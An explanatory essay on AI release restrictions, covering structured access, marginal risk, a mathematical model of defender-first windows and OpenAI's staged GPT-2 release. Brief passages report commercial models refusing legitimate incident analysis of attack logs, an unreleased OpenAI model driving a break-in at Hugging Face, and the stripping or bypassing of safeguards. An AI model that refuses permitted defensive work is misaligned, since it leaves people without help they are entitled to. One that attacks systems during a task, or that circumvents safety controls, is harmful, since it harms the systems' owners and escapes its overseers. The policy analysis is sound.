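# Is restricting the release of an AI model a safety measure or a product decision?

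## What restricting a release means, and the two ways to describe it

A company that has trained an AI model has to decide who may use it. It can release the model generally, to anyone who signs up or pays, or restrict it to its own staff or to people and organisations it has approved. Since 2019, when OpenAI released the text generator GPT-2 in steps over nine months, companies that restrict access have usually said they do so to prevent harm. Critics answer that this is an ordinary decision about what to sell, and that it often suits the company's publicity, costs or competitive position.

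Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was at the centre of this dispute in 2026. In April it released Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, to selected organisations only. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later defended this as four months of holding back for safety, as Constantin (2026) reported in *I take responsibility*. But the AI critic Gary Marcus wrote in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* that the supposed danger had lasted two months, that Anthropic's valuation had leapt in the meantime, and that the company then added some guardrails and sold the model to anyone who could pay.

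On 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up with development, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). It also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The company's shares, which had been trading for less than two weeks, rose about 7% at the opening, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). Several prominent safety researchers had already broken with Anthropic, some because they thought it was pushing the industry toward AI that builds its own successors.

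### From internal use to open weights

A trained model consists of a file of numbers, called weights, and the software that runs it. The developer can release the weights or keep them on its own servers and answer users' requests. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) starts from this difference. A model is both information that people can copy and a tool that they can use, and a developer can let people use the tool without giving them the information.

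Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, orders release options from closed to open: fully closed, staged, hosted, available through an API (an interface that lets other software call the model), downloadable, and fully open. The more open the release, the more easily outsiders can study the system and the less control the developer has over it. A developer can gate access at more than one of these levels, for example by vetting the users of a hosted service or the recipients of a download.

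| Release option | What users get | What the developer can still monitor | What the developer can still change or withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Nothing | All use by its own staff and systems | Everything |
| Staged release | A smaller version, or access for a first group, then more | Depends on whether a stage hands over files or hosted access | Later stages, but no file that is already out |
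| Gated hosted access | Answers from the developer's servers, for approved users | Who asks, and what they ask | Filters, quotas, single accounts, the whole model |
| General hosted access, by chat or API | The same, for anyone who signs up or pays | Accounts and requests, with less knowledge of who stands behind them | The same |
| Gated download | The weights, for approved users | Who received the first copies | Future downloads only |
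| Open weights | The weights, for anyone | Very little, unless a hosting platform cooperates | Nothing in existing copies |
| Fully open | Weights, training data and code | Very little | Nothing in existing copies |

The main dividing line between types of release is whether others can download the model's weights. In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) list what a host can do after release: monitor usage, limit its rate, investigate abuse, cut off a user, update the safeguards, and retire the model. The developer can do none of this with a downloaded copy. Anyone with a copy can also change it. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 70B, a large open-weight model from Meta, for under $200 of computing. A safety test of the original model is therefore weak evidence about the safety of versions that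 others make from it. Partnership on AI, in *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, adds that the original developer cannot decommission systems that others build on open weights.

Gated downloads are harder to classify because they fall in between. Stability AI planned to release its image generator Stable Diffusion in stages, starting with a hosted version, but the weights leaked after 12 days. Solaiman still counts gating as a barrier to sharing, but an unreliable one, because researchers pass files around and the developer can't detect it.

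The developer of a hosted model can cut off every user, which nobody can do with an open-weight model. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Mythos 5 and from Claude Fable 5, a model on general sale. To comply, the company switched off both models for every customer (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026).

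Shevlane calls the deliberate use of this control "structured access", meaning that the developer arranges a controlled interaction between user and model. Structured access needs two kinds of control. Use controls determine who may do what, either inside the software (a model that refuses, a filter on its answers) or in the procedure around it (vetting, rules, quotas). Controls on modification and reproduction stop the user from getting round the use controls by retraining or copying the model. An early case was GPT-3, which OpenAI offered through an API from 2020. OpenAI approved the users, allowed harmless uses such as extracting keywords, banned spam, judged uses involving social media posts case by case, and could block anyone whose requests broke the rules.

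*Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between whether a model is available and whether people can use it. Anyone may download Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, but running it takes at least $200,000 worth of processors, not counting the servers. The Chinese company Moonshot, which published the open-weight model Kimi K3 in July 2026, recommends running it on a cluster of at least 64 specialised chips, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026). A hosted chat window requires almost no skill or money, so it may put a model within reach of more would-be criminals than a free download does. But a download lets people use the model without supervision, which is most valuable to those with resources.

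### A safety measure, or editorial control

On the first description, a restriction is a safety measure because it lowers expected harm, the harm of each possible outcome weighted by its probability. Fewer people with bad intentions get the model, the developer catches some of those who do, and other people gain time to prepare. Some people outside Anthropic accept this in particular cases. *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, an article in the business newsletter Stratechery, says the cautious roll-out of Mythos was justified by what the model could do to computer security, but also notes that users can get around a released model's guardrails through prompting.

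The second description treats a restriction as editorial control, comparing the developer to a publisher. A newspaper that declines an article decides only what appears in its own pages, and another outlet may still print it. Similarly, a developer's refusal applies only to its own product. It doesn't affect rival models or open weights that people have already downloaded, and if one of those can do the same job, the refusal changes little except who gets paid.

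Some critics worry more about power than about futility. The Stimson Center, in *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*, warns that limits on access concentrate control over AI. Shevlane had already considered a version of this objection, that a company with a commercial interest in selling AI services decides who gets which abilities and is accountable to nobody for the decision. Part of the reply is that governments could set the rules for access, as they do for the sale of alcohol to minors. Shevlane also doubts that open release spreads power as its defenders hope, because each user is free to use the model but has no say over what the others do with it. That is a fair point against open release, but it does not show that the company should decide who gets access. The objection about power would stand even if a restriction prevented a great deal of harm.

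A restriction can be both a safety measure and a product decision. Any restriction that a company chooses for itself is editorial control, in the sense that the company is deciding about its own product. The dispute is over whether the restriction also reduces harm. People who call a restriction "only a product decision" tend to combine two complaints, that it achieves nothing and that the company had other reasons for it.

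The effect question is whether the restriction leads to less harm than there would have been without it. The motive question, which has to be answered separately, is why the company imposed the restriction and whether the company would keep it if doing so became expensive.

GPT-3 shows how a self-interested restriction can reduce harm. Shevlane notes that OpenAI had commercial reasons for selling access through an API, as well as worries about disinformation. OpenAI could close spammers' accounts only because it had kept the weights, and closing them had the same effect whatever its reasons. Shevlane also describes the opposite case, a Microsoft chatbot called DialoGPT. Its makers feared that it would produce offensive text, so they published the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce any text. Nothing suggests that their worry was insincere, but users could get the full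 chatbot by finding substitutes for the missing code online.

Commey's general reason for keeping the questions apart is that controlled access protects subscription revenue, usage data and customers' dependence whether or not it makes anyone safer. Evidence that a restriction was profitable is therefore not evidence that it was useless. The motives for publishing weights deserve suspicion too, because a company may do so to make a competitor's product worthless or to set the industry's standard, while other people are harmed by misuse. The 7% rise in Anthropic's shares is evidence that the pause did not put investors off, but not of why Amodei ordered it.

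Motive still helps predict how long a restriction will last. A company that restricts a model because scarcity helps sell it will stop when scarcity stops helping, and outsiders who rely on the restriction would like to know that beforehand. The most useful evidence of motive is probably what a company gives up. Anthropic, for example, kept the data of Fable's customers for 30 days to detect misuse, and wrote that this policy had real costs for its business. This would be stronger evidence if someone other than Anthropic had measured the costs.

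### Marginal risk and the charge of safetywashing

Measuring the effect of a restriction requires a baseline. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) define marginal risk as the risk that a model adds beyond what people could already do with closed models or older technology such as web search. If a chatbot repeats alarming facts about a pathogen that are already on Wikipedia, the marginal risk may be close to zero. Withholding a model completely prevents harm equal to the marginal risk of releasing it. That figure can be negative if defenders would have gained more from the model than attackers.

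Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps for an assessment:

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Establish how much of this harm already occurs without the model.
3. List the defences that already exist.
4. Show what the model adds, given that harm and those defences.
5. Ask how easily new defences could meet the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

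They then checked seven published studies of misuse against the list and judged six of them incomplete. Those six had not shown any added risk, though this did not make them wrong. In its own preliminary results, the group found that open models added considerable risk for sexual images of real people made without consent, since anyone could adapt an image model to a particular person and run it on a phone. It rated the added risk as low for automated searches for software flaws. That rating, from February 2024, is now dated because models have since become far better at this work.

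Most evaluations still do not systematically compare a model with what is already available, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists the added risk of open-weight over closed models as unknown. A comparison on release day would not settle the question, because users keep modifying open weights afterwards. Kapoor and colleagues also warn against treating closed release as the safe baseline, since users get past the safeguards on hosted models too. Their framework measures risk without weighing it against the benefits of a release, so a company cannot rely on it alone to decide what to do.

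A company is safetywashing when it claims safety progress it has not made. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) uses the word for organisations that mislead others into believing they are substantially reducing AI risks. Its main example is a company that advertises better reasoning as better adherence to human values. *Safetywashing* (2024) applies the term to safety benchmarks whose scores rise simply because models become more capable, and names public relations as one of the causes of safetywashing.

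Both works are about research and testing. Applied to releases, the charge of safetywashing would be that a company presents a commercial or technical decision as a reduction in risk. The charge would then be mainly about whether the restriction reduces risk. A restriction that reduces harm is not safetywashing in this sense, even if the company enjoys the publicity. A sincere company can still come close to safetywashing if it announces a protection it never checked.

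### Four checks

Withholding a model delays only people who have no other way to get the same ability, so the first question is whether the people of concern could get a substitute. According to Commey, they could build a comparable model, steal the weights, train a copy on the model's answers (distillation), buy access through a middleman, or wait for a competitor's release. The wait may be short. Commey reports that in July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute tested hacking ability and found that the best open-weight models matched closed models from four to seven months earlier. That is the gap between release dates, and a given criminal may need longer to put the new model to use.

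Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) quotes Adam Gleave, who runs the research organisation FAR.AI, for the sceptical view that "you're only as safe as the least safe model on the market." This is too strong as a general rule. It holds for people who can find and run the least safe model, and for tasks that model can do. A model that can find a flaw may be unable to break into a network without human help, so the claim has to be checked for each task. Anthropic made a similar argument in June 2026, when it objected that the ability that had alarmed the government was widely available from other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. That is consistent with holding Mythos back in April if the two decisions concerned different abilities.

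A delay in release helps only if someone uses it. A company may create a defender-first window by giving selected defenders a model before the public gets it, but a flaw that a defender has found and not yet repaired is still open to attack. Commey's condition is that the defenders finish deploying their protection before attackers find a substitute and before the public release, and Commey's mathematics gives the odds of meeting it. Without records of who had access and what they repaired, Commey writes, nobody can tell a head start from "privileged access that never became protection". Such records can exist, since *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) concludes that the firms with early access to a frontier model through Anthropic's Project Glasswing did remove flaws before attackers used them.

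A restriction also has to address the way the harm would occur. Limits on public access address misuse by the public, but not theft of the weights or harm a model causes while its own developer is running it. For example, an unreleased OpenAI model was the main driver of a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

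Finally, outsiders may find it hard to verify the company's claim. Developers mostly assess their own models, which is quick but, as Toh and Jain observe, leaves out independent verification. Restriction makes this worse, since only the developer can examine a model that it keeps to itself. Developers can still let outsiders test their models. Shevlane suggests giving outside researchers controlled access to a model that stays private, and Anthropic says that the US government, the AI Security Institute and several private organisations spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before its release. Such tests show how hard safeguards are to break, but measuring how much harm they prevent would also require knowing what the people they stopped did next.

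A restriction can pass some of these checks and fail others. It might stop a petty fraudster who has no alternative but barely hinder a state intelligence agency that has several. The approved companies might repair their software in time while a small hospital outside the programme never hears of the flaw. Meanwhile, the weights could be stored on a poorly guarded server.

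## When withholding a model reduces harm: a worked model

Whether a delay reduces harm depends on who has to wait, how long they wait, and what defenders do in the meantime. Commey has built a mathematical model of the release decision from these factors. Its inputs are illustrative assumptions, so it can't be used to judge whether a particular company was right. It is useful for showing which facts an argument about delay needs, and how much the answer changes when one of those facts is different.

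### Three groups and four policies

Commey divides potential users into three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as a state agency or a well-funded criminal gang, have the means to look for a substitute when the developer refuses them access. Opportunistic adversaries misuse whatever is easy to get, and their number grows as access gets easier. Dispersed defenders are the many software maintainers, companies and public bodies that protect their own systems, often without the money or contacts to get a substitute.

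The developer chooses among four policies:

- keep the AI model under controlled access;
- open a defender-first window, and publish the weights when it ends;
- publish the weights at once, with default safeguards such as training to refuse harmful requests;
- publish the weights at once, with almost no restrictions.

"Release" here means releasing open weights, so the results apply only partly to a company deciding when to start selling a hosted model.

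Under controlled access, each group finds a substitute at a random time and at a constant rate. The baseline rate for sophisticated adversaries is 0.95 a year, so adversaries who are still looking have about a 1.8% chance of finding a substitute in any given week, however long they have been looking. The chance of still having nothing after t years is e^(−0.95t), and the average wait is 1/0.95, or about 1.05 years. Defenders have a baseline rate of 0.70 a year, so their average wait is about 1.43 years.

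A substitute counts only if it is adequate for the task in question. If a group can get one by several independent routes, such as theft, distillation and a rival's release, the rates add up. Three routes at 0.3 a year each give a combined rate of 0.9 a year, or an average wait of about 13 months. Blocking one route completely would lengthen the wait only to 20 months, so a developer that secures its weights perfectly may still delay the group less than it expects.

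### Who loses most from a delay

Commey's first proposition compares how long each group has the ability under restriction, giving later years less weight through a discount rate of 35% a year. A group that finds substitutes at rate s has the ability for a share s/(s + 0.35) of this weighted time. At the baseline, that is 73% for sophisticated adversaries and 67% for defenders. Restriction leaves the adversaries with an advantage exactly when they find substitutes faster than the defenders.

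The estimated value of restriction depends heavily on the discount rate. At 35%, harm two years away counts about half as much as harm today, so even a short delay is valuable. At 5%, sophisticated adversaries would have the ability for 95% of the weighted time, and restriction would look nearly pointless against them. Commey keeps the discount rate fixed in all the simulations, so they don't show how much the estimate changes with it.

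The second proposition concerns a single date. Because release gives everybody the ability immediately, the increase in a group's chance of having it by that date equals the chance that the group would otherwise still lack it.

| Group | Rate of finding a substitute | Average wait | What release still adds after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 0.95 a year | 1.05 years | 39% of the full ability | 15% |
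| Dispersed defenders | 0.70 a year | 1.43 years | 50% | 25% |
| Opportunistic adversaries | Close to zero | No realistic route | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

The percentages measure access, which is worth more to some people than to others. Advocates of open weights could cite the first two rows, where release gives defenders more additional access than the adversaries people worry about most, but those adversaries may still benefit more. In one of Commey's counterexamples, adversaries find substitutes four times as fast as defenders but get five times as much use out of the AI model. After a year, release benefits adversaries slightly more (0.68) than defenders (0.61). If defenders find substitutes faster instead, release can benefit adversaries several times as much as defenders.

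The case for restriction depends more on opportunists, the group in the last row. They have no other route to the ability, so a restriction keeps nearly all of it from them for as long as it lasts. A company that cites foreign intelligence services to justify withholding a model may be citing the group that the restriction delays least.

### The chance that a head start works

In Commey's model, a head start is useful if protection is in place before the adversary finds a substitute and before the public release. Commey expresses this condition as a probability. Let m be the rate at which defenders finish, s the rate at which the adversary finds a substitute, and w the length of the window in years.

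The chance that defenders finish during a very short interval dt around time t is m × e^(−mt) × dt. The chance that the adversary still has nothing at that time is e^(−st). Multiplying the two, and adding up the results over all the moments from the start of the window to its end, gives the chance of success:

m/(m + s) × (1 − e^(−(m + s)w))

The bracket is the chance that either the defenders finish or the adversary succeeds during the window. The fraction in front is the chance that, if either happens, the defenders finish before the adversary succeeds.

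Suppose defenders take six months on average (m = 2) and s = 0.95. A three-month window works about 35% of the time and a one-year window about 64%.

| Length of window | Defenders finish first | Adversary finds a substitute first | Public release comes before either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months | 35% | 17% | 48% |
| Six months | 52% | 25% | 23% |
| One year | 64% | 31% | 5% |
| No end date | 68% | 32% | 0% |

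A three-month window usually fails because the developer ends it too early. With a one-year window, almost all the remaining failures happen because the adversary obtains a substitute, so extending the window further achieves very little. The chance of success can rise above 68% only if the defenders work faster or the adversary is slower.

The formula matches the fifth proposition in Commey's paper. The paper's baseline assumes somewhat faster defenders (m = 2.5), which raises the two chances to about 42% and 70%. It also gives a discouraging example, in which defenders need two years on average and the adversary three months. A one-year window then succeeds 11% of the time, and a longer one barely helps, because the maximum for any window is one in nine (11.1%).

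The 35% result describes one representative deployment. If many recipients work at the same rate, it is also the average share who finish in time, which is perhaps the more natural reading for a programme with dozens of members. The figure doesn't include defenders outside the programme.

### When release overtakes restriction

Ranking the policies requires values for harm and benefit as well as access. Commey starts with a simple version in which harm rises in proportion to ability. Let H be the harm that sophisticated adversaries would do if they had the ability from the first day. Let B be the net value of everything else that release brings, which is the gains to ordinary users and defenders, minus the extra misuse by opportunists and a one-off loss because nobody can recall open weights.

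At the baseline rate, sophisticated adversaries have the ability for 73% of the weighted time anyway, so restriction prevents only 27% of H. Release is better if B is larger than that. In these terms, the third proposition is that release and restriction break even when

s = 0.35 × (H − B)/B

If B is a quarter of H, the break-even rate is 1.05 a year, which is an average wait of about 11 months. Release does less harm overall if adversaries find substitutes faster than that. If B is half of H, the break-even wait is nearly three years.

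The threshold may not exist. If misuse by opportunists is bad enough to make B negative, withholding is better even if every sophisticated adversary finds a substitute. If B is greater than H, release is better even if none of them do. "They will get it anyway" is therefore an incomplete argument for release, because it addresses H but not B.

The full version of the model compares all four policies and assumes that a large lead for the adversaries does disproportionate damage. At the baseline values, a defender-first window of 1.72 years scores best at −1.067 (higher is better), just ahead of open weights with safeguards at −1.112. Controlled access scores −1.459 and nearly unrestricted weights −1.955. Commey warns against treating 1.72 years as a recommendation, because it is close to the model's two-year maximum.

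To test how firm this ranking was, Commey tried 2,048 combinations of values for 13 inputs. Open weights with safeguards came out best in 43.6% of them, the defender-first window in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and nearly unrestricted weights in 6.8%. These are shares of the combinations Commey chose to try, not probabilities. With narrower ranges for the inputs, controlled access came out best in only 7.7% of combinations. With wider ranges, it came out best in 32.3%, almost level with safeguarded open weights at 33.4%. The 43.6% figure is therefore weak support for open weights, because it mostly reflects the choice of ranges.

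The simulations are more useful for showing which inputs change the winner. Controlled access won in 2.5% of combinations when misuse by opportunists (the petty criminals whom a release would equip) was in the lowest quarter of its range, and in 38.2% when it was in the highest. The speed of adversaries made less difference: controlled access won in 25.3% of combinations with the slowest quarter of adversaries and 12.9% with the fastest. Over these ranges, the amount of misuse by opportunists mattered more than how soon a well-funded adversary would catch up.

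The good result for safeguarded open weights also depends on a debatable assumption. In the baseline, sophisticated adversaries can remove the safeguards, but the safeguards still deter 62% of opportunistic misuse, while making the AI model 13% less useful to defenders. That much deterrence is plausible if each petty criminal has to remove the safeguards, but much less so if one skilled person does it and posts the altered weights for everyone else.

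### Testing the assumptions

The constant rate is the easiest assumption to fault. Substitutes often arrive when a competitor publishes a model, and competitors may follow at a fairly regular distance. For example, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, found a lag of four to seven months in hacking ability. A regular lag makes very early substitutes unlikely, which favours defenders. Suppose a substitute always arrives exactly six months after the original, and m is still 2. A three-month window then works 39% of the time and a one-year window 63%, compared with 32% and 49% under a constant rate with the same six-month average. So for a given average wait, the formula understates how often a head start works. The baseline average of more than a year may be too long, though, which would make the formula overstate it.

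Commey also assumes that the groups' timings are independent. This assumption fails when a new open-weight model reaches adversaries and defenders on the same day, or when defenders' work informs attackers. For example, anyone can locate a flaw by comparing the patched program with the old one, and users remain exposed until they install the patch.

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) presents a rival model that includes this route. It treats the release decision as a game in which the developer first chooses a window, and then a defender and an attacker race in weekly rounds. The defender must find a flaw, write, test and ship a patch, and then wait about nine weeks for users to install it everywhere. The attacker must either find the flaw and write a program that exploits it, or work backwards from the patch.

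The attacker's path is shorter, so giving everyone a better AI model does not help the defender much. When both sides moved from GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, to Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks in the game rose from 0.27 to 0.34, and the defender's losses hardly changed. Giving only the defender the new model lowered the frequency of attacks to 0.26. Across four upgrades from one AI model to a later one, a window in which only the defender had the new model was the best choice in 80% to 95% of the simulated cases. For Mythos Preview, the best window was 24 weeks when the two sides were racing over two flaws, and about 12 weeks when they were racing over one.

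The attacker in this game never finds a substitute, which weakens what looks like much stronger support for defender-first windows than Commey offers. The attacker keeps the previous generation of AI model until the window closes, however long that takes. The 80% to 95% therefore reflects uncertainty about what the models can do, not about whether the restriction holds. At Commey's baseline rate, a sophisticated adversary has a 35% chance of finding a substitute within 168 days. The other inputs are weakly grounded too. Landolt and colleagues took the success rates for each step from five imaginary experts, all played by OpenAI's GPT-5.1, and had to choose a value for the cost of delay because no public data exist. They treat the result as support for letting defenders go first, not as a precise estimate of how long the window should last.

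Commey's model also simplifies access by assuming that a group has either an adequate substitute for the restricted AI model or nothing. A weaker AI model might find half of the same flaws. Attackers with such a partial substitute could do some of the harm the restriction is meant to prevent, even before a full substitute exists, and excluded defenders with one would lose less from the restriction.

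The model also omits leaks from the selected users, which is hard to defend. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) described a report that a private chat group had got into Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it, partly through a contractor's access. We can add a leak to the formula as another route for the adversary. If it adds 0.5 a year to s, the chance that a one-year window works falls from 64% to 56%. Admitting more organisations protects more systems but also makes a leak more likely, so the best number of recipients is not simply as many as possible.

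### Lessons from publishing research and disclosing flaws

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) ask when publishing AI research helps attackers more than defenders. On the attackers' side, they consider whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or from each other, and whether they could use it. Publication most helps attackers in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it.

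The same considerations apply to defenders, and some others apply only to them. Publication protects people only if someone works on a solution, a good solution is possible, and it can spread at a reasonable cost. Software flaws generally meet all three conditions. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many computers install it automatically.

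Some weaknesses can't be fixed with a software patch. In 2003 a researcher published a method for working out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys, and the only complete fix was to replace the locks. Criminals who fake a chief executive's voice on the telephone exploit people's habit of trusting familiar voices, which no patch can remove. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing a significant fraction of AI research would harm security, and that this would happen more often than in computer security.

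If no fix exists, m is zero, and a defender-first window has no chance of success, however long it lasts. Early access for defenders therefore suits an AI model that is dangerous because it can find software flaws. It offers much less protection against a model that helps with fraud, or with designing a virus for which nobody can make a vaccine.

Shevlane and Dafoe disagree with Commey about how to treat what rivals are about to publish. Commey counts rival releases in the rate at which adversaries find substitutes. Shevlane and Dafoe would leave them out of the decision and have researchers ask what rule they would want the whole field to follow. Commey's approach is right for measuring a restriction's effect, because a restriction does not prevent harm that a rival's product would have caused anyway. But it is a dangerous way to choose a policy. If every developer uses a rival's release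 to justify its own, all of them release, and each can truthfully say that its own decision made little difference.

Computer security has a closer parallel to the defender-first window. A researcher who finds a flaw usually tells the software's maker first and publishes later. According to Landolt and colleagues, the usual delay became 90 days, with a possible 30 more. Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, found that a software maker typically releases its patch later than is best for society, and that a body acting in the public interest should shorten the protected period before publication to speed up the patch. A longer period does not always produce a better patch.

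In the window formula, by contrast, defenders work at the same speed whatever the deadline, so a longer window always looks safer. A shorter window can be safer if it makes defenders work faster. With m = 2 and s = 0.95, a six-month window works 52% of the time. If cutting it to three months made defenders work twice as fast, the chance would rise to 57%. Nobody knows whether selected users of an AI model would work faster to meet a deadline, and an overworked volunteer who maintains free software may have no spare time. But a window with no announced end has a drawback that the formula leaves out, which is that defenders have no deadline to meet.

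Canann (2019) reached a related result in *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*: disclosing a flaw can be the best policy only when hackers can easily search for unknown flaws. The break-even rate for release rests on similar reasoning, since secrecy protects less when attackers can easily manage without the secret. AI makes the search easier, which strengthens the case for disclosing individual flaws quickly. Disclosing a flaw lets people repair it, but releasing the AI model lets people find many more, so the same argument doesn't show that developers should release the model quickly.

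### Private profit and social welfare

The ranking so far is based on each policy's effect on everybody, but a company ranks the policies differently. In Commey's notation, the developer's payoff is its profit minus the fraction of the harm that it has to bear itself, for example through lawsuits. A developer that bears 5% of the harm would publish weights for a profit of $10 million even if it expected $150 million of harm to other people, because its own share would be only $7.5 million.

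The same gap can produce too much restriction. Controlled access brings the developer income, while the protection that excluded defenders would have achieved does not appear in its accounts, so it may keep a model gated long after the head start has ended. Landolt and colleagues describe the opposite error, in which a developer losing sales during the window closes it sooner than society would want. Whether a profit-seeking company makes its window too long or too short depends on whether it earns more from restricting access or from wider sales.

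The difference also matters to whether withholding a model reduces harm, because Commey assumes that the developer keeps to its announced timetable. Defenders who plan six months of repairs around a promised six-month window lose much of the benefit if the developer releases the model after three. Commey suggests tying the end of a window to results, such as tested patches and support for organisations that could not repair their systems alone. A company that agreed to such conditions would also give outsiders some evidence of its motives, since it could no longer end the window whenever it wanted to increase sales.

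### What someone would have to measure

Commey lists six quantities that nobody has measured. One is how long sophisticated adversaries need to get an adequate substitute by any route. Another is how long various defenders need to get one legally, and at what cost. The gap between two models' release dates doesn't measure either of these waiting times.

The next quantity is the time from access to working protection. Measuring it requires recording when each recipient got the AI model, when it had a tested fix, and when most users had installed the fix. Findings are easier to count than repairs, and public reports may cover only the findings. In July 2026, the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearing house that passes AI-assisted discoveries of software flaws to defenders. The White House reported that the work of receiving and ranking these discoveries had begun, but gave no repair times.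 The patching done under Project Glasswing is a better source, at least for its members.

A fair account must also include how restrictions hinder defenders. Commey asks how much additional protection wider access would have produced, and how often a provider's controls block legitimate work. In one example, Hugging Face staff investigating a break-in at the company wanted AI help to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker, but the commercial models they tried refused because the material contained real attack commands. The staff finished the analysis with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model they ran on their own machines. One incident can't show how common such refusals are, and Hugging Face did not name the providers.

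The remaining quantity is how many attackers could get the model only through easy public access, and how much harm they would do. A developer can't observe these attackers while it withholds the model, and if it releases open weights, it learns about them too late to reverse the decision. In the simulations, whether controlled access came out best depended more on this number than on the speed of sophisticated adversaries. If the developer hosts the model and opens access to gradually larger groups, it can count the misuse at each step and get at least a rough estimate while it can still withdraw the model.

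## GPT-2 in 2019: a release in stages

In 2019 OpenAI tried to release GPT-2 gradually and look for misuse at each step. At each step, it put a larger version of the model online for anyone to download.

### The announcement and the four steps

OpenAI had trained GPT-2 on eight million web pages to predict the next word. The model could continue a few lines of text for several paragraphs in the same style. On familiar topics such as Brexit, it wrote reasonable text about half the time. It also made odd mistakes, such as describing fires burning under water.

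Some staff had worried about this ability before anyone outside OpenAI knew of it. Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, draws on 42 interviews with AI researchers, including OpenAI staff quoted under pseudonyms. One senior member of OpenAI remembered people saying in 2018 that the company shouldn't release the model before the American midterm elections. That winter, the same person used it to generate fake news about Theresa May and was startled by how good the output had become.

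OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the misuses the company feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or fake posts on social media, and spam and phishing. OpenAI published a paper and a small version of the model, but withheld the full model, the training data and the training code. It called this an experiment and wrote that it was not sure the decision was right. It acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the work, but hoped to limit how many organisations did so at first and to give the field time to discuss the problem.

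In its February post, OpenAI promised only another public discussion in six months, not further releases. It announced the staged release in May, when it published the second version.

| Date in 2019 | Size of the version released (parameters) | What came with it |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | A paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Samples from all four sizes and a simple detector |
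| 20 August | 774 million | A model contract for sharing unreleased models, and a first report |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | A better detector and an updated report |

(Early accounts give the first two sizes as 117 and 345 million, because OpenAI had miscounted.)

Between stages, OpenAI gave four outside groups access to the larger versions. Cornell University studied whether readers believed the text, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies looked at how extremists might use it. The University of Oregon worked on bias, and the University of Texas at Austin worked on detecting generated text. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's own report on the episode, includes the standard contract. Partners could not pass the model on or use it commercially, and had to show OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before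 submitting it. OpenAI could block publication only on grounds of safety.

### What OpenAI and its partners measured

Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain ran the Cornell research. In an early experiment, a person generated several articles with GPT-2 and chose which ones to show readers, as a propagandist might. In one group, 72% of readers judged the articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. In the post announcing the release of the 774-million-parameter version, OpenAI wrote that such results made it more cautious about releasing language models.

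The second experiment removed the human editor. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger versions, all from the first sentence of a New York Times article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. For each version, 200 people recruited online read one story apiece and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. Kreps and McCain combined the ratings into a score out of 10, which averaged 6.07 for the 355-million version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full model. The difference between the last two scores was not statistically significant.

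OpenAI gave this small gap as a reason for publishing the full model. The reasoning is sound for marginal risk, since the 774-million-parameter version was already public. But if a company compares each version only with the one before, it can justify a large total increase in risk through a series of small ones. The experiment also included no human-written articles, so it could not show how close GPT-2 came to real journalism.

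OpenAI's best detector was about 95% accurate on text from the full model, but even that would produce many false alarms where machine-written text is rare. Suppose a machine wrote 100 of the 10,000 posts on a website, and the detector was wrong about 5% of both the machine-written and the human-written posts. It would catch 95 of the machine-written posts but also flag 495 human-written ones, so about five in six of the flagged posts would be human-written. OpenAI estimated that a working system would need to be at least 99.9% accurate. Someone could also retrain the model to avoid detection. When OpenAI retrained GPT-2 on Amazon reviews, the accuracy of one of its earlier detectors fell to 76%, compared with 50% for guessing.

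The Middlebury researchers retrained GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist writings. Each version soon picked up the vocabulary of its sources and mostly kept to their positions. The researchers' analysis of keywords and topics showed that GPT-2 could produce propaganda, but not that the propaganda would persuade anyone.

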